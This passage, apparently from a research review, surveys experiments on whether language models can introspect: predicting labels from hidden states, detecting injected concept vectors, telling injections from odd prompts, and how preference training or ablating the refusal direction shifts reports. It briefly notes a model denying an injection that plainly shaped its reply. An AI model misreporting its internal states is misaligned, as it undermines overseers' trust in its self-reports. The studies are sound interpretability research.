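Finally, models may be able to use information that they don't put into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used games instead of self-reports. A model does better in these games if it acts on its own confidence or anticipates its own answer. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong, though limited, signs of both abilities. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report, also finds that recent models can base decisions on their confidence, and attributes some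 of the differences between question formats to how cautious each model is. These games concern single questions, where a model can use its current state. Nobody has yet used them to test whether a model knows how it tends to behave across many situations.

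## Reports about a model's own internal activations

Researchers can check a model's report about its hidden states only if they know what those states were. Some measure the states and ask the model to predict the measurements. Others change the states and ask the model whether it notices anything.

### Labels taken from hidden states

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took the measuring approach in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They used short descriptions of actions, some of them wrong, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The experiment has four steps:

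1. Run the sentences through the model and record its hidden states.
2. Choose a direction in the hidden states and measure how far each sentence lies along it. This can be the direction that a probe uses to separate wrong actions from acceptable ones, or a principal component, a direction along which the states vary a great deal.
3. Divide the sentences into a high group and a low group, and label them accordingly.
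4. Start a new conversation, show the model up to 499 labelled sentences, and ask it to label others.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled new sentences considerably better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it can monitor its activations.

Singh and colleagues point out that a model may be able to work out the labels from the sentences alone. If "high" mostly means "wrong", a model can learn this from the examples and label new sentences by their meaning. The researchers therefore shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe. The probe's direction still measured a real property of the hidden states, but it no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

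Llama might fail this test even if it could read its hidden states, because 499 examples are too few to identify an arbitrary direction in a state made up of thousands of numbers. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a Qwen model that accepts very long prompts, using more examples than there are numbers in a state, but accuracy was still low.

For principal components, classifiers trained only on the words of each sentence, before the model had processed them in context, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. Ji-An and colleagues also found that models can raise or lower such measurements on request, but if the measurements depend on the meaning of the text, a model can do this just by writing about something else.

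Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used labels that describe a conflict between a model's knowledge and a claim in the prompt. One prompt cites Encyclopedia Britannica as saying that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, then asks who made it. To measure how strongly the model held each answer, they copied hidden states from its reply into a second prompt that asked it to talk about "x". They counted how often the resulting text mentioned Nissan (the true answer) or Fiat. They then sorted these strengths into three groups and asked the model to predict the group after showing it 30 labelled examples.

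Llama-3-70B predicted 46% of the labels for true answers and 54% of those for false ones. Classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on only the two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat", scored 50% and 55%. Gemma-3-27B scored 48% and 42%, and the corresponding classifiers scored 57% and 50%. The names alone therefore contain enough information to do as well as the models did, so success on this task doesn't require privileged access. The comparison isn't a fair test of skill, though, because the classifiers had 450 training examples.

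### Adding a concept to the activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic instead changed a model's activations. He made a vector for "bread" by recording the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the vector to the activations while the model read the question and wrote its reply.

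A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last rule excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from what it had already written. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though with that many trials its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

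Most trials failed. The model usually did not detect weak injections, and strong ones made it talk about the concept without answering the question. Sometimes it denied an injection that was plainly affecting its reply, as when it added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean".

Lindsey found that injections didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. The model might have claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about the concept, so he also tried a prompt that let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors were much less effective, and Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100 even when they were as large as a concept vector at four times the strength used in the main tests.

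The results depend heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept.

The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so a model can't tell the trials apart by reading it. Singh and colleagues accept that this experiment requires privileged access, but they dispute what the model has access to.

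### An injected thought or a strange prompt

A model that reports an injection may have detected only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, something unusual happens only when there is an injection, so Singh and colleagues added trials with an unusual prompt and no change to the activations. The prompt's opening lines told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every reply.

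Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials. It reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model could answer only that a thought was injected or that none was, and neither answer describes a manipulated prompt well.

The researchers therefore also offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's replies in one of two versions of this test.

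| What the researchers did | Model reports nothing | Model reports an injection | Model reports prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Added a concept to the activations | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Wrote the strange prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the model can't reliably distinguish the two manipulations. But its answers weren't random. When it reported any interference, it said the cause was an injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a strange prompt. In the other version of the test, it performed near chance and mostly chose "injection". Qwen3-32B mostly reported that nothing had happened.

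The 55% is also surprising because the strange prompt was visible to Llama, and a model that reads "You are obsessed with sushi" can recognise prompt manipulation without introspection. Llama may have misunderstood the question, in which case the test is weaker evidence about its access to its activations.

The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues injected vectors using the settings at which each model detected them best, which for Llama-3.1-70B in the main tests meant layer 2 of 80. A vector added there passes through almost the whole network, much as a word in the prompt does. Claude detected injections best about two thirds of the way through its network, where an injected vector should resemble an input less. The results support Singh and colleagues' claim that Lindsey's design can't separate awareness of tampering from a general sense that something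 is odd, but they are weaker evidence that no model could tell the difference.

### Noticing without identifying

A correct report may also contain very little information. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open-weight models. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials and named the right concept on 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm in trials without an injection, though the researchers ran only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

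"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it.

Three further experiments separate noticing from naming:

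- The researchers put the concept word in the model's earlier acknowledgement of the instructions, writing "Bread." where it would have said "Ok." At the layers with the largest effects, this raised Qwen's correct naming by 17.7 percentage points and its detection by 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
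- They measured when the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects a disturbance, and that the continuing injection then makes it more likely to say words related to the injected concept. Anyone who saw the word "bread" in the model's reply could name the concept equally well, so correct naming adds little evidence of privileged access.

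At many layers, Qwen reported an injection in *another* model just as often as in itself when asked. The researchers therefore concentrated on layers where it said yes much more often about itself. Even there, at one setting, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and it answered yes in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These false claims suggest that an injection makes the model more willing to agree to strange things, but they don't explain the whole effect, because it answered yes about its own injections more often than to either of these questions.

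### What preference training adds

In Lindsey's tests, base models often reported injections that hadn't happened and did no better when one had. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the training stage at which this changes. They used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model after every stage. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning gave many false alarms and couldn't tell injection trials from ordinary ones. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), false alarms fell to about zero and the model still detected some real injections.

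The researchers then further trained the supervised version in several ways, using 5,000 ordinary preference pairs. The table includes the developers' own versions for comparison.

| Version of OLMo | Detections minus false alarms | Injections detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' supervised version | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Developers' DPO version | +9.8 points | 3.5% |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
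| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points | 3.6% |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred replies only | −13.5 points | 4.6% |

Comparing good replies with bad ones seems to be what matters. Another method that makes such comparisons worked equally well, but imitating the preferred replies did not work. The topic of the pairs of replies made little difference, since any single subject area was enough and none was essential.

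This is the most direct evidence that preference training can elicit self-knowledge, but a change in the model's default answer could produce much the same numbers. Suppose two models differ only in their default answer. An injection disrupts each model on a quarter of trials, and a disrupted model answers yes half the time. If the first model otherwise always answers no, it will report 12.5% of injections and have no false alarms, a difference of +12.5 points. If the second otherwise answers yes 90% of the time, it will report 80% of injections and have a 90% false alarm rate, a difference of −10 points.

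The mechanism that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma-3-27B partly fits this account. Certain features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering no and are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, respond to particular kinds of change soon after the injection. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes.

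To test this, the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal activity during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed activity into ordinary trials, the model reported injections that hadn't happened up to 25.1% of the time. The gates behave this way far less clearly in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed them.

For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, a vector and its opposite both triggered detection, which could not happen if a single direction controlled the answer. So the circuit does more than simply push the model towards "yes". Post-training may therefore add a firm default of "no" that unusual activity can overturn. This would fit the effect of preference training on confidence, since in both cases the model settles more firmly on one answer.

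Some post-training also seems to hide the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, on the theory that models learn to deny having internal states. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Under the bell-curve assumption used in earlier sections, the rates after removal imply an AUROC of about 0.90. The original model would have the same AUROC if its true false-alarm rate were about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Removing the direction may therefore have lowered the model's threshold for reporting an injection without improving its ability to detect one.

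A prompt can have a similar effect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detection of injected concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Again, a lower threshold could explain both changes. The researchers had already found signs of the injection in the model's middle layers when it denied noticing anything, so the document probably helped it report information it already had. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would need 3.17 bits.

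### Whether second-order computation is a fair demand

Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and second-order computation for introspection in the strong sense, so even perfect detection of injections would not be enough. Suppose injections make a hidden state unusually large, and the model reports tampering whenever a state exceeds a certain size. Its reports could be very accurate without anything in the model representing that state *as* its own. They point out that labelling a film review as positive also depends on hidden states, and nobody considers that introspection.

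The demand is a fair reply to Lindsey, because his own definition of introspective awareness includes it. He requires the report to come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", rather than from an impulse to say "love". He acknowledges that his evidence for such representations is indirect.

This condition is too strict for self-knowledge in general. Singh and colleagues don't test it directly, and say that a model could pass their three-option test without meeting it. People might not meet it either, since on some theories we infer our own mental states in the same way as other people's. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* likewise adopts a conception of introspection that doesn't require direct awareness of one's own states. And for someone who wants to know whether a model's activations have changed, a reliable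 signal is enough, whatever it represents.

A user needs the detector to respond to tampering itself, not to something that often accompanies it. Singh and colleagues suggest practical ways to check this. If a detector seems to rely on the size of hidden states, researchers can test it on large states without an injection and on injections that leave the size unchanged. A real monitor should also respond to many kinds of abnormality and affect other behaviour, such as how much the model hedges.

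Gemma's circuit partly meets the generality requirement, since many different vectors suppress the same gates. The best evidence for effects on other behaviour comes from another of Lindsey's experiments. He made it look as if Claude had answered a question with the unrelated word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. Claude normally called the answer an accident, but it tended to accept the answer as intended if he had added the vector for "bread" to its activations from before the answer. Claude was apparently comparing the word with what it had computed beforehand, though this doesn't show that it represented its intention as an intention.

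Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested whether a report and the behaviour it describes depend on the same parts of the network. They trained versions of Qwen3-32B to follow invented preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o, and compared 32 versions that described their preferences accurately with 32 that didn't. The overlap between the parts used for choosing and for reporting averaged 0.34 in the accurate versions and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical use of the network. This is evidence that an accurate report has the same cause as the behaviour, but it doesn't establish second-order computation.

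### Training small models to notice

Yes-or-no questions are a poor test for small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected an injection into its activations, and also asked it questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections shifted its answers towards yes by the same amount on both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 across settings. The equal shifts support the main text's conclusion that the model was not really detecting injections, although an appendix treats the same correlation as evidence that it was.

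The researchers therefore used questions where a general tendency to say yes doesn't help. In the localisation test, the model must pick the altered sentence out of ten. In the strength test, it must pick which of two altered sentences received the stronger injection. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on localisation alone, using examples of each model's own altered activations. The table shows results for concept vectors added at varying layers.

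| | Localisation, average | Localisation, best setting | Strength, average | Strength, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 1B, before | 9.6% | 15.4% | 30.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 1B, after | 60.6% | 100% | 47.8% | 100% |
| Llama 3B, before | 14.4% | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3B, after | 34.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Llama 8B, before | 16.8% | 100% | 44.1% | 100% |
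| Llama 8B, after | 28.3% | 100% | 48.1% | 100% |

Hahami and colleagues report that training carried over to the strength test, where the 1B model averaged 52.2% when it also learned to name the concept. That is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and because the model started well below 50%, most of the gain came from no longer being systematically wrong. At the best setting, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, which is better evidence that the training carried over.

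The 3B and 8B models could already answer perfectly at some layer and strength before training, so training mostly extended an existing ability to more conditions. The 1B model had shown no such ability at any setting, so its training must have built at least the route from its hidden states to its answer. The training material also mattered, since the model's average localisation reached only 14.9% when it trained on random vectors instead of concepts.

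A much smaller intervention supports the view that larger models have a latent ability to detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. On concepts left out of training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and correct identification by 54.7, with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same whether or not a concept has been injected, it can't carry information about the injection, so it must help the model use information that is already there.

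Fine-tuning with adapters provides weaker evidence that models can report their own activations. According to Singh and colleagues, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-32B model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But training on injections can give a model a mechanism for that one task, much like attaching a probe to its output. In that case, success shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the original model could report it. Singh and colleagues therefore tested only models without such training.

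### Information without a report

Studies from the second half of 2026 directly compare a model's activations with its reports about them. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights while they answered ordinary test questions. No model's reports of whether its activations had changed were more accurate than chance (pooled AUROC 0.5007). A linear probe on the same activations was right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. A model fine-tuned to report such changes made no mistakes on 100 altered and 100 unaltered trials, even though the vectors used to alter its activations were not in its fine-tuning data.

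Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it was less confident in that answer when he had altered its activations. Its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647, so its reply carried a little information about the alteration that a test of the answers alone would have missed.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tracked both kinds of information through the training of OLMo 3 32B. They added a vector to the model's activations on one of nine sentences, asked the model which sentence it was, and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations. The table shows results for the setting where the finished base model did best, in which the vector was four times as large as a typical activation and was added at the first layer.

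| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even on a network with random weights, the probe scored well above the 11.1% expected from guessing, so the architecture alone preserves information about which sentence the researchers altered. In other random networks, a probe could still find this information 256 tokens after the end of the list, with no question in the prompt. Because the information is so easy to find, Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at localisation without any broad ability to inspect its own computation. The model's accuracy also depended on where the vector was added, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers added it a few layers later.

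The base model picked out the altered sentence 89.6% of the time without any preference training, while the base version of its successor, OLMo-3.1, couldn't reliably answer yes or no when asked about a change. Answering yes or no requires a threshold for how unusual the model's state must be before it reports a change, but choosing among nine sentences doesn't. Preference training may supply that threshold rather than the underlying information. The two studies used different layers, injection strengths and questions, and Rubin and colleagues say that theirs doesn't test Macar and colleagues' finding directly. Giving both tests to the same copies of OLMo, at the same settings, would show whether DPO improves the model's ability to tell altered states from unaltered ones or only changes its default answer.

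A model that answers both tests correctly may still be relying on something other than the state it describes. Rubin and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Tang, Kim and colleagues, which found that accurate reports about internal signals can depend on other signals that usually occur with them. The models depended less on these other signals after training in which the researchers altered the internal signals themselves.
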